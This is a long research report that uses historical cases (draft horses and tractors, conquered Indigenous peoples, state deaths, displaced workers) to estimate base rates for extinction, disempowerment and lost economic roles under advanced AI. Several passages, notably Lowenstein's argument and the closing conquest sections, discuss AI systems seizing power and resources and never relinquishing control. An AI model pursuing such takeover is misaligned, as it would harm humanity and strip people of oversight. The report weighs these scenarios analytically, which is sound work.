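Some economists cite comparative advantage as a reason to doubt that machines could ever leave people without useful work. Even if a machine is better at every task, its lead will be larger at some tasks than at others, so it makes sense to leave the tasks where its lead is smallest to the weaker worker. The economist Tim H, who writes on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple example to show why comparative advantage did not protect horses.

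In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but ploughing an acre costs it 10 ton-miles of hauling, while the same acre costs the horse only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough each day can arrange the work in several ways:

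| Arrangement | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles hauled |
|---|---|---|
| Horse ploughs 1 acre, tractor ploughs 2 and hauls | 3 | 30 |
| Tractor ploughs 3 acres and hauls, horse hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Tractor does everything, no horse | 3 | 20 |

The horse is best used for ploughing, as the theory predicts. This frees a fifth of the tractor's day for hauling, which adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what the horse could haul by itself. Whether the farmer should keep the horse depends on what those 10 ton-miles are worth.

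Suppose hauling pays 12 cents a ton-mile, so the horse adds $1.20 a day. If it costs $1.00 a day to keep, it is worth keeping. Now suppose a tractor costs $4.00 a day to own and run, and can earn $6.00 a day by hauling at that price. People will buy more tractors until competition pushes the price down to about 8 cents. The horse then adds 80 cents a day and still costs $1.00, so the farmer saves 20 cents a day by getting rid of it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

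Comparative advantage shows which job a worker should do if the worker is there anyway, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay for the worker's food. A horse's value also depends on the number of tractors. If a farm has only one tractor, its time is scarce, so a horse that frees some of it is valuable. Once farmers can buy as many tractors as they like, a horse's acre is worth no more than a fifth of a tractor's day costs.

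Feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and those 63 hours a year of somebody's time, and the tractor did not make any of these much cheaper. Cheaper feed could have kept horses in use if total upkeep had fallen as fast as the value of their work.

### What became of the horses

The total could have fallen by 89% in several ways, some worse for horses than others. At one extreme, owners could have let every animal live out its life and bred fewer replacements. At the other, they could have sent healthy animals to slaughter.

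The first description was more accurate in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode report that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms that year and that federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6%. They attribute this partly to farmers' affection for their old animals, which many kept after buying a tractor.

The real share of horses that went to these plants was probably even lower. In Csorba's table, the source of the 6%, the number that "disappeared" is the fall in the total from one year to the next. Foals born during the year offset some of the losses, so more than 314,000 animals must have died or left. If the herd needed replacements at the rate the Department of Agriculture gave in 1931, about a million died or left, and the 19,000 that went to these plants were about 2% of them. However, the 19,000 excludes any animals killed on farms or at plants without federal inspection.

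But the share was unusually low in 1940. It rose to 23% in 1946 and 49% in 1956, as plants turned more horses into food for dogs and cats. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered between 1940 and 1958, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million. Slaughter therefore equaled 30% of the decline, five times the share in 1940. His series starts in 1940, so it doesn't cover the 1920s and 1930s, when the total fell by more than 11 million.

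It is harder to say whether horses' lives got better or worse. The American Museum of Natural History describes city drivers who beat or neglected their horses or made them pull more than they could bear, and many of the horses died young. Chicago carted away more than 9,000 horse carcasses in 1916. A horse kept for weekend riding probably works much less and has an owner who is fond of it, but it may also spend most of the day alone in a stable, which is hard on a herd animal.

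If "worse than before" compares the riding horses of 1999 with the cart horses of 1900, the change was probably an improvement, but the cart horses themselves did not benefit. For horses alive during the change, the relevant comparison is with how they would have lived without tractors. Many had less work. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used work animals used them on fewer than ten days a year. But when a horse had lost half its market value, its owner also had less reason to pay for a vet and more reason to sell it for meat. Nobody measured welfare well enough at the time to show which effect was larger.

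### Horses that were never born

The number of draft animals fell by over 23 million between 1918 and 1960, mostly because breeders produced too few foals to replace the animals that died. Breeding fewer foals may not have harmed anyone, since a foal that is never conceived does not suffer or miss anything.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists at some point, so the foals that were never born are no loss. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare across all lives, so a world with fewer good lives is worse, other things equal. But if the typical cart horse had a life of pain and exhaustion, fewer such lives would be an improvement on that view.

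For a base rate, it is simplest to count loss of welfare and the fall in population separately. Loss of welfare concerns only animals that actually live, so those never born do not count towards it. Someone who holds the total view can also count the fall in population, but should state whether they think the missing lives would have been good.

Births also matter in the human case because of who controls them. Owners controlled whether horses bred, and had gelded most of the males. In 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions. Many people would see nothing wrong with a smaller human population if people freely chose to have smaller families, but it would be disempowerment if somebody else made that choice for them.

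### Scoring the case

| Outcome | Result for US draft horses |
|---|---|
| Extinction | No. Around 3 million remained on farms at the low point |
| Permanent disempowerment | Does not apply, since horses had no self-rule to lose |
| Loss of welfare | Disputed |
| Loss of economic role | Nearly total |

The last row also depends on the measure used. Horses and mules supplied 89% of the draft power on American farms in 1920 and 3% in 1960. The number of animals fell more slowly. Csorba found that 85% of the horses and mules still on farms in 1956 did at least one day of farm work that year. Annie Lowrey, in an *Atlantic* article that DeLong quotes, compares 26,493,000 working farm animals in 1915 with 700,000 a century later, a fall of 97%.

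The case of draft horses gives a rate of 0% if we count extinction and close to 100% if we count lost work. The table has no row for the large fall in population, which is what most people remember. Draft horses are also only one case, which people cite because it turned out badly for the horses, and other working animals might have fared differently.

### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief popularized the comparison of workers to horses. Tim H traces his use of it to 1966. In a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Leontief argued that humans would become less important in production just as horses had. He thought workers who lost their jobs would not always be able to find others, since nobody could have found new work for all the horses.

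He also explained why lower pay would not solve the problem. Farmers could have delayed the tractor by cutting their horses' oats, but tractors kept improving and a horse can only eat so little. Human wages have a similar floor. In a 1982 essay that Conversable Economist (2016) quotes, he argued that the future would differ from the past because earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were starting to replace mental work.

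All of this concerns the loss of an economic role. Leontief did not predict that people would die out or live in poverty, because he expected them to use politics to prevent it. Leontief (1979) wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. For people, he wanted shorter working hours and payments to top up wages.

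Human employment held up much better over the following decades than Leontief had feared. This does not refute the comparison with horses, because horse employment also held up through a century of steam engines.

### Lowenstein's argument for extinction

Lowenstein draws a much darker conclusion from the same history. He uses horses as a stand-in for humans in a world with superintelligent AI, and focuses on the resources needed to keep someone who is no longer useful. People are fond of horses, but in 1915 it took 93 million acres of cropland to feed the country's horses and mules, plus a similar area of pasture. Once tractors could do the work, farmers didn't have to hate horses to have a reason to use that land to grow food for people instead. By 1960 only 5 million acres of cropland still went to feeding horses and mules.

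Lowenstein argues that an AI system with its own goals would face the same incentive. Humans need land, energy and materials that it could put to other uses, and unless it valued humans for their own sake, it would not leave them enough to survive on. He also argues that neither trade nor competition between AI systems would protect humans, though both are common sources of reassurance. Trade would fail for the reason the ploughing example shows. As for competition, it gave each farmer a stronger reason to switch to tractors.

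The argument is strong on incentives, but it goes further than the evidence about horses. Horses did not die out, and by 1999 there were more of them on farms than in 1960, although hardly anyone needed them for work. People were fairly rich and moderately fond of horses, which was enough to sustain millions of them. To predict human extinction from this history, one has to assume that AI would care less about people than people care about horses, or that it would want the resources more.

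*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to supply this missing step. It argues that horses survive mainly because people like them and have no better alternative. If people could buy an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride, far fewer real ones would remain. Similarly, an AI that wanted something humanlike could probably make something that suited it better than actual humans. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on what an AI would want, and counting horses can't support or refute a claim about that.

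The website also notes that a human population collapse on the same scale would be the worst event in human history. An 89% fall from today's population would remove more than 7 billion people but leave enough survivors to avoid literal extinction. The human population could shrink as fast as the horse population did only if billions of people died early. Horses live for perhaps 25 to 30 years, so if breeding stops, they can disappear within a few decades. Most people alive today would still be alive in forty years even if nobody had another child.

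### Owners, voters and parents

The usual reply to these comparisons is that humans, unlike horses, own property, vote, and decide for themselves whether to have children. Each of these powers blocks a particular part of what happened to horses.

Horses were property and could not own the tractors that replaced them, but people can own land, or shares in the companies that make the machines, and live on the income. This protects the welfare of those who own enough. Votes matter more for the many people who own very little, because a government can tax the owners and pay everyone else. Leontief's proposals depended on this kind of redistribution. People also control their own reproduction, which protects them from the slow decline that removed most horses, whose owners decided that the next generation was not worth raising.

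None of these powers preserves an economic role. A person with a good pension, a vote and three children can still have no work to offer that anyone would pay for. On this reply, then, the fourth outcome could still happen, but loss of welfare or extinction need not follow.

The reply is circular when the outcome counted is permanent disempowerment, because property and votes are themselves forms of power. They work only while courts enforce ownership and governments obey elections. If people kept control of those institutions after machines had taken over their work, they could probably avoid the fate of the horse. Horses never had such control, so their history provides no evidence about whether people would keep it. Lowenstein's argument concerns AI systems powerful enough to take what they want, and legal ownership would offer little protection against them.

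## Conquered and displaced peoples who survived

The peoples that European empires conquered had their own governments, land and work before the conquest, so all four outcomes can apply to them, which was not true of wild animals or draft horses. Their history gives some idea of how often a group that controls its own institutions keeps them when a stronger group arrives.

### Deaths in the Americas after 1492

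Nobody counted the inhabitants of the Americas before Europeans arrived, so every figure for 1492 is a reconstruction. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) collects 119 published estimates for seven regions and adds them together in every possible combination. The central figure is 60.5 million people, and half of the totals fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million. By 1600 the population had fallen 90%, to about 6 million.

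Scholars have argued about the starting population for decades. Some relied on early colonial censuses, which give low totals because officials took them after the first epidemics. Mexico's first comprehensive census dates from 1568, nearly fifty years after the Spanish landed. Others worked backwards from death rates, which led Henry Dobyns to an estimate of 112 million. Koch and colleagues included every estimate without judging its quality, so their total depends partly on how many scholars published high or low figures.

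The dispute affects the number of deaths much more than the rate. If 6 million people were alive in 1600, then

share lost = 1 − (6 million ÷ starting population)

Raising the assumed starting population from 40 million to 100 million nearly triples the number of dead, from 34 million to 94 million, but raises the loss only from 85% to 94%. The loss is much smaller only if the starting population was very low. Koch and colleagues applied this calculation to 13 other population estimates. Nine imply a loss of 85% or more, but the lowest estimate, from 1939, implies a loss of 29%.

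The 6 million is uncertain too, because researchers have published only seven regional figures for the first half of the seventeenth century. DNA provides a partial check that doesn't rely on colonial records. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding adults that would account for the genetic variety in a group. Effective population size fell by an average of 90% over the last 20 generations, from 59% on the Pacific coast to more than 99% among some Mexican peoples. Some of the decline may have begun before Europeans arrived. *A genomic perspective on South American human history* cites studies in which numbers in some areas had already stopped growing or started to fall by then, though most of the evidence puts the highest mortality after their arrival.

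Epidemics caused most of the deaths. Smallpox, measles and influenza reached people who had never been exposed to them, and a new disease often killed about 30% of those still alive. Eight such epidemics would leave 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of the original population. Koch and colleagues add that war, slavery and famine made the diseases deadlier, because too few people were healthy enough to harvest crops or nurse the sick.

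All of these rates count individuals. The rate for whole societies is lower, at least in Brazil. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) reports that about 75% of known indigenous societies there died out and more than 95% of the population was lost. It gives the 75% as background and does not show the calculation. If the 238 contacted societies that remain are the other quarter, there were once about 950. That total leaves out societies that vanished before anyone recorded them, so the true share that died out could be higher.

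A society can disappear without all its members dying, because the last of them may join a neighbouring people or the colonists. *Reconstructed Lost Native American Populations from Eastern Brazil* describes how geneticists used DNA from living descendants in Brazil to reconstruct the ancestry of vanished populations.

### Crash and recovery in the Amazon

Some Amazonian peoples had no sustained peaceful contact with outsiders until the twentieth century, so researchers can follow their populations in censuses. For 22 groups, Hamilton and colleagues had population estimates from before contact that were on average 5.5 times larger than the populations at contact, a fall of about 82% before peaceful relations began. The 24 groups with censuses after contact lost another 43% on average. Populations were lowest about nine years after contact, and the median group at its smallest had 108 people.

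About 85% of the surviving groups grew in the years after contact, typically by around 4% a year, which is among the fastest growth ever recorded in a human population. At that rate, a group that had shrunk to a fifth or a sixth of its former size would recover in about 43 years. But part of the growth came from people joining from other groups, and part came because epidemics had mostly killed the very young and the old, so the survivors were mostly adults who could have children.

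The recovery rate describes only groups that survived long enough to be counted repeatedly. In the paper's simulations of the century after contact, groups of two people died out 98% of the time, while groups of more than 500 almost never did. When the paper appeared, only one man was left of a people in the Brazilian state of Rondônia whose name for themselves outsiders never learned. Outsiders called him Tanaru, after the area where he lived, and he died in 2022.

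The death rate also depended on what the outsiders did. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, gathered records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. On average an epidemic killed 25% of the population within a year, but individual rates ran from under 1% to 97%. Deaths fell as the years passed after contact. The fitted curve is

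death rate = 0.26 × e^(−0.036 × years since contact)

so the expected rate halves about every 19 years, from 26% at contact to about 1% a century later. The curve explains only 19% of the variation between epidemics, and much of the rest may come down to medical care.

Kim Hill, one of the paper's three authors, was present within weeks of several first contacts. He reports that deaths fell almost to zero when a team stayed on site, treated people around the clock and brought food. In one band of Northern Ache in Paraguay, contacted in 1978, one person in 25 died of causes related to contact. Missionaries reached another Ache group the next year and stayed, and none of its 35 members died. Among the Yora in Peru, missionaries gave good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. These are one researcher's field observations, with no controlled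 comparison, but disease alone does not easily explain them. In these cases, the weaker side's survival depended on whether the stronger side chose to help and kept helping.

### Māori

Māori were one of the better-armed peoples the British met. Perhaps 100,000 lived in New Zealand when James Cook arrived in 1769. Disease, wars between tribes that had acquired muskets, and later the loss of land reduced them to about 42,000 by the 1896 census. Many colonists at the time expected them to die out. In the 2023 census, nearly 890,000 people identified as Māori.

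It is difficult to say when the Māori lost self-rule. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020), a guide to a list of the world's states since 1816, lists four Māori polities, including Ngāpuhi and Waikato. It gives 28 October 1835 as the end date for all four and replaces them with a single state, New Zealand, which lasts until February 1840. A group of northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence on that day in 1835, but Waikato's leader did not sign it until 1839, and Waikato governed itself until British troops invaded in 1863. The Crown then confiscated about 1.2 million acres of Waikato's land.

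The 1840 date refers to the Treaty of Waitangi. The chiefs gave up sovereignty to the Crown in the English text, but in the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they granted *kāwanatanga*, or governance, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, their full authority as chiefs. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry with Māori and non-Māori members, concluded in 2014 that the northern chiefs who signed that February had not ceded sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown has sovereignty regardless. Māori have regained some power through seats in parliament, their own schools and broadcasters, and settlements such as the one Waikato reached in 1995, which came with an apology and NZ$170 million, but they have not regained the power to overrule parliament. The Māori historian Ranginui Walker subtitled his history of the country *Struggle Without End*, which suggests that he considered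 the conflict unresolved.

The two welfare comparisons from the start of the report give different results for Māori. Their life expectancy was probably about 30 in Cook's time, fell to around 25 by 1891, and had risen to 73 for men and 77 for women by 2017–2019. That is still about seven years less than for other New Zealanders. Life expectancy also doesn't cover everything that Māori scholars include in welfare. The psychiatrist Mason Durie compared health to a meeting house with four walls, which stand for body, mind, spirit and family. On his model, a people that lives longer but has lost its land and language may still be unwell.

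Māori never lost their economic role. In the 1840s and 1850s they grew much of the settlers' food and shipped wheat to Australia, and later generations worked on farms and in factories.

### Aboriginal Tasmanians

For about a century, textbooks gave Tasmania as the standard example of a people wiped out by colonization. Between 3,000 and 15,000 people lived on the island when the British settled there in 1803. Colonists took the grasslands for sheep, and in the war that followed in the 1820s, each side killed hundreds of the other. The government then moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to a settlement called Wybalenna on Flinders Island, where most of them died. The remaining 47 moved back to the Tasmanian mainland in 1847. When a woman named Truganini died in 1876, newspapers called her the last Tasmanian.

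Other Aboriginal Tasmanians outlived Truganini, who died in 1876. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna, lived until 1905, recorded songs in her own language and had 11 children. Other families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. Sealers abducted many of these women, but Patsy Cameron, an Aboriginal elder and historian who descends from them, argues in *Grease and Ochre* (2011) that they also built a new community, where they passed on their skills and knowledge. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Aboriginal organizations dispute how many of them have Tasmanian ancestry, but agree that some do.

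People who declared the Tasmanians extinct were counting only those with no European ancestors. Under that rule, a people can become extinct through intermarriage while its population is growing. Few people would apply the rule to the English, who would have become extinct several times. If membership depends on descent and recognition by the community, as Aboriginal Tasmanians hold, the extinction rate for this case is 0%, even though the great majority of the people alive in 1803 died without surviving children.

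The label had practical effects, because a people that no longer exists can't claim land or ask for the return of its dead. The state museum displayed Truganini's skeleton until 1947, against her expressed wishes. Her people's descendants cremated her remains in 1976, and in 1995, after decades of campaigning, they obtained title to 12 areas of land. They have recovered some control but are very far from running the island.

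In 1846 eight people who had been removed to Wybalenna petitioned Queen Victoria to stop a hated superintendent from returning. They described themselves as free people who had given up their country under an agreement, and said they had kept their side of it. Their generation was worse off than the one before it in length of life, health and safety, and in the petition they also complained of broken promises and arbitrary punishment.

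Loss of economic role hardly applies here, because settlers had convicts to work for them and never depended on Aboriginal labour, except on the sealing islands, where Aboriginal women's hunting kept the households fed.

### The Taíno of Hispaniola

The Taíno lived on Hispaniola, the island now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic, when Columbus arrived in 1492. The size of their population at that time is disputed. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported 4 million inhabitants, and modern scholars working from his report have proposed between 60,000 and 8 million. The island's first census, in 1508, counted 60,000. The population therefore fell by more than 99% in those 16 years if the highest estimate is right, and did not fall if the lowest is right. Koch and colleagues criticize the lowest estimate for ignoring the deaths that people described at the time.

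Spanish forces had defeated the last independent Taíno chiefdoms by about 1504. A later rebel leader, Enriquillo, held out in the mountains for more than a decade and won a treaty in 1533, but no Taíno state survived. The language also disappeared, apart from words borrowed into other languages, such as "hurricane" and "canoe".

Unlike the Tasmanians, the Taíno were in great demand as workers. Colonists forced them to mine gold and grow food, and when too many had died, brought in enslaved people from other islands and then from Africa. Their economic value did not protect them, and it probably shortened their lives because the colonists could replace workers who died.

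It is harder to say whether the Taíno are extinct than whether Aboriginal Tasmanians are, because Taíno descendants have no unbroken line of political institutions or language. Many Puerto Ricans, Dominicans and Cubans have some Indigenous ancestry. José Barreiro, a scholar of Taíno descent, has documented families in the mountains of eastern Cuba who identify as Indian and have kept farming and healing practices. No Taíno person of the sixteenth century left a written account, so historians have to learn how that generation fared from Spaniards such as las Casas, who wanted to make his readers angry about how the Taíno were treated.

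| Outcome | Māori | Aboriginal Tasmanians | Taíno of Hispaniola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No, unless mixed ancestry disqualifies people | Disputed |
| Loss of self-rule | Yes, partly regained | Yes, with some land returned | Yes, never regained |
| Loss of welfare | Severe for over a century. Longer lives now, but shorter than their neighbours' | Severe for those who met the settlers | Severe for those who met the Spanish |
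| Loss of economic role | No | Mostly does not apply | No |

These three cases are too few and too hand-picked to give a rate, but loss of self-rule is the only outcome on which the record is clear for all three.

### States that died and came back

Political scientists have counted that outcome across many more cases. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. This is narrower than disempowerment because it does not cover who runs the schools or owns the land, or how long the loss lasts. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died about once every three years, and around a quarter of all states died violently at some point. About half of those that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

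| Outcome counted | Approximate share of states |
|---|---|
| On the map in 1816 and gone today | almost half |
| Died violently at some point, 1816–1945 | a quarter |
| Died violently and have not returned | an eighth |

The figure in the first row comes from Fazal's *State Death*, a longer study of the same question. It is higher than the others partly because it includes states that merged with a neighbour, as many small German states did. It also leaves out states founded since 1816, many of which appeared after conquest had become rare. The last row is half of the second.

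Counts of state deaths depend at least as much on which states are included as on how death is defined. Most researchers use the Correlates of War list, which has 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, because it required a state to have diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Butcher and Griffiths use a broader test in a 2025 book and find about 219 states in the same year, according to *Before Colonization*, a review in the Asian Review of Books. Most of the additional states were in Africa and Asia and had largely disappeared by 1900. Griffiths (2025), in *Colonization*, calls this possibly the largest extinction of states in history.

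A list that requires a diplomatic mission tends to leave out the states most likely to die, which makes conquest look rarer than it was. Fazal notes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never opened missions there, and that this kind of snub often came before an invasion. All 120 entries that Butcher and Griffiths added to their own list had ended by 1944. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), which introduced the longer list, includes 482 states between 1816 and 2016. Fewer than 200 exist today, so roughly 60% of the entries have ended, though some ended peacefully and a state that died and returned can appear more than once.

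Decolonization is a counterargument to all this. Grace and Young include it among their replies to the second species argument, arguing that powerful countries don't wipe out weaker ones and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. The point is hard to dispute when the outcome is extinction, but whether it holds for loss of control depends on what counts as a country.

Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies* defines colonies in terms of today's nation states. Nearly every colony counted this way became independent, because the list consists mostly of countries that gained independence. It omits Punjab, Sindh and Waikato, which are now parts of larger countries. The data also cover only eight colonial powers and leave out Denmark, whose former colony Greenland is still part of the Danish kingdom.

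Who took power at independence also matters. In India, Ghana and Indonesia, colonists were a small minority, and the new governments came from the peoples they had ruled. In the United States, Peru and Australia, the descendants of settlers took over, and independence did not return power to the peoples who had governed the land before. Peru counts as a success for decolonization in 1821, but the Inca state did not come back. Decolonization is good evidence that a conquered majority can regain control from a distant minority, but much weaker evidence about peoples outnumbered by newcomers.

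### Whether any loss is permanent

Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided up the whole of Poland by 1795. A historian who scored the case in 1900 would have recorded more than a century of foreign rule with no end in sight and could reasonably have called it permanent. Poland returned in 1918, disappeared again in 1939 and is independent today. The score for the same country therefore changes with the date:

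| Year of scoring | Has Poland lost self-rule? |
|---|---|
| 1900 | Yes, for 105 years |
| 1920 | No |
| 1940 | Yes |
| 2000 | No |

The effect on an overall rate can be just as large. Fazal's figures suggest that about 25 out of 100 states died violently. Scoring each one soon after its conquest would give a disempowerment rate of 25%, but scoring them now gives about 12%, because half have returned. Cederman, Girardin and Müller, in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, describe a low point in the twentieth century when only a third of the states that had existed a hundred years earlier were left. A count made then would have put the loss at 67%, just before empires began to break up and the number of states rose again.

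Waiting longer gives better evidence of whether a loss is permanent, but it can't prove that it is. Suppose 100 states were conquered a century ago and 50 have since regained independence. If each remaining state has an even chance of regaining it in every further century, about 25 will still be under foreign rule after two centuries and about 3 after five, and the share lost forever is zero. If the remaining 50 will never return, because settlers have replaced their people or nobody speaks their language any more, the share lost forever is 50%. Both possibilities fit the record after one century. A second century would help to tell them apart, but even a thousand years without another return would not rule out a later one.

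Some losses that had not ended when they were scored may still end later, so counting them gives only an upper limit on the permanent share of past losses, provided no permanent loss was wrongly scored as a recovery. Forecasts about AI require the permanent share itself, which no collection of past conquests contains.

The reasons for the recoveries are more informative than their number. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a state returns. *Rethinking the End of Empire* lists other causes scholars have identified, including wars and economic slumps that weakened empires, the preferences of other powerful states, and a shift from dynasties to peoples as the source of legitimacy. Since 1945 a norm against conquest has also protected most states, but it has limits. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes political scientist Dan Altman's finding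 that large conquests have become less common while small seizures of territory have continued.

Nearly all of these causes required the conqueror to grow weaker, face a rival, or change its mind. In an AI takeover, AI systems that don't act as humans intended would gain effectively all power, leaving no outside state to help. Such systems might also never age, go bankrupt, or lose interest. If so, the return of half of conquered states would be a poor guide to humans' chance of regaining power.

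### Which causes would carry over to AI

Most of the deaths in the Americas came from disease, which AI systems don't carry. Conquered peoples who had long shared diseases with Europe did not suffer similar losses. India's population, for example, grew under British rule despite terrible famines. So a forecast about AI should not treat the 90% loss after 1492 as the result of conquest alone. An AI system could still help design a pathogen, but that would be a deliberate attack, whereas the epidemics that followed first contact were mostly accidental.

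Competition for land carries over to AI better. Tasmanian settlers wanted pasture, and the Crown wanted Waikato's farmland for colonists. Lowenstein saw the same incentive in the land used to feed horses, but here the land belonged to people. An AI system might seek much more land than the settlers did.

Conquerors also relied on local allies. Thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, fought beside the Spanish in Mexico, and some Māori tribes fought for the Crown. These allies had their own reasons, and many benefited for a time. Something similar could easily happen with AI, as governments or companies might hand more and more power to a system that gives them an advantage over their competitors. Rivalry between great powers also seldom saved the states between them. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that states lying between two rivals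 are especially likely to die. This counts somewhat against the hope that competing AI systems would each protect humans from the others.

Conquerors' dependence on local labour helped some peoples and harmed others. The British needed Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to rule India, so Indians could resist by refusing to cooperate. The Taíno were just as useful to the Spanish but had no such leverage, because the colonists could force them to work and import others when they died. Humans could win independence from AI systems the way India did only while those systems still depended on human work.

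Conquered peoples clearly survived in part because their conquerors were human. Colonists and colonized had children together, which is how many Tasmanian and Taíno families continued. Both groups needed the same air, water and food, so no conqueror had a reason to make a region unfit for human life. They could also learn each other's languages and appeal to shared ideas of justice, as the petitioners at Wybalenna did when they insisted that the Queen's government keep its agreement. The superintendent they complained about returned, but the government dismissed him the following year and then closed the settlement.

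Being the same species did not guarantee decent treatment, since the same government had sent them there. Because AI systems learn from human writing, they might understand human appeals better than colonial officials did, but they could understand an appeal without caring about it. These cases provide no evidence about human extinction, because the winners were human too.

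## Workers replaced by machines

Most of the conquered peoples kept an economic role, sometimes against their will. Workers replaced by machines are the main example of people losing such a role. How often this has happened depends on whether a case is a task, an occupation, a person, an industry or human labour as a whole.

### Tasks and occupations

Machines have often taken over nearly all the work in a task. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) reports that the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth fell by 98% during the nineteenth century. Yet the number of weaving jobs rose over the same century, because cloth became so cheap that people bought more than 50 times as much,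 enough to outweigh the fall in labour per yard.

Bessen also counted whole occupations. He traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010, using an existing scheme that matches old census categories to new ones. The census merges an occupation into a broader category when it becomes too small, so he looked at every occupation that had changed its name or merged, and judged the reason for each change. Only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

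Fox News reports that 32 other occupations disappeared because they lost their customers, as in Bessen's example of the boardinghouse keeper. Another five, such as telegraph operator, relied on technology that became obsolete. A telegraph operator put out of work by the telephone might reasonably count that as losing a job to a machine. The rate is 0.4% if we count only automation, 2.2% if we add obsolete technology, and 14% for all causes.

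The larger omission is occupations that shrank but didn't disappear. Bessen notes that there are far fewer typesetters and telephone operators than there used to be, but both occupations count as survivors. Draft horses would count as survivors by the same test, even though their numbers fell sharply. The count also starts in 1950, after many older trades had already disappeared.

Bessen attributes the low rate to machines usually taking over only some of an occupation's tasks. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew. Teller numbers have since fallen a long way, as customers switched to online banking. In 2013 a group of researchers judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and loan officers. Three years later, Bessen pointed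 out that none of the 37 had been fully automated, though he accepted that future AI might be different.

### Telephone operators

An occupation can survive while most of the people in it lose their jobs. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed equipment that let callers dial for themselves. It usually converted a smaller city all at once, and the year varied by city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses those dates to compare cities that had switched with similar ones that had not. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch.

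The researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to follow the women who held these jobs through changes of name at marriage. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that kept their switchboards. Ten years later, operators whose cities had replaced their switchboards were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators and about 4 points less likely to have any job (about 7 points for those who had been over 25 at the start). Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

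These effects look small compared with the loss of more than half the jobs, partly because many operators would have left work within ten years anyway. They also don't include the hardship of the first months. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere. The other 27, or 35%, had neither kind of job.

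Young women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. Feigenbaum and Gross looked at white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group the company mostly hired from. Operator jobs equal to 0.66% of this group disappeared, but the share with any job barely changed. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. The best estimate is that the lost jobs were replaced, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the data can't firmly rule out that none of them were. The researchers also found no fall in wages, but they could have missed one of up to 10%.

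### Handloom weavers

Britain's handloom weavers fared much worse. They had first prospered because spinning machines in factories made yarn cheap, which created a huge demand for weavers. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that their number peaked at nearly a quarter of a million around 1810 to 1820, and that they earned more than building labourers for about two decades.

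Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Employment barely fell at first, because weavers with few other options kept working for less. A count of jobs in 1820 would have shown almost no loss of economic role, even though weavers' pay had collapsed.

The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in hand weavers' wages. Allen reports that only a small number of firms had installed it by 1820, and that the worst of the fall came in the 1820s. Weaving was also easy to learn, and thousands of people had crowded into it during the boom. But as power looms became faster, the number of hand weavers fell too. Factories gave the new jobs largely to women and paid them less than hand weavers had earned. Bessen can therefore count weaving as a growing occupation, while Acemoglu and Johnson use it as their main example of workers whom machines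 made poorer.

### Farming and the growth of other work

Farming is the largest case of an industry coming to need far fewer people. Tractors replaced horses and many of the workers who drove them. About 41% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, according to the US Department of Agriculture. The number of farm workers fell from around 12 million to under 3 million, even though the country's population nearly quadrupled.

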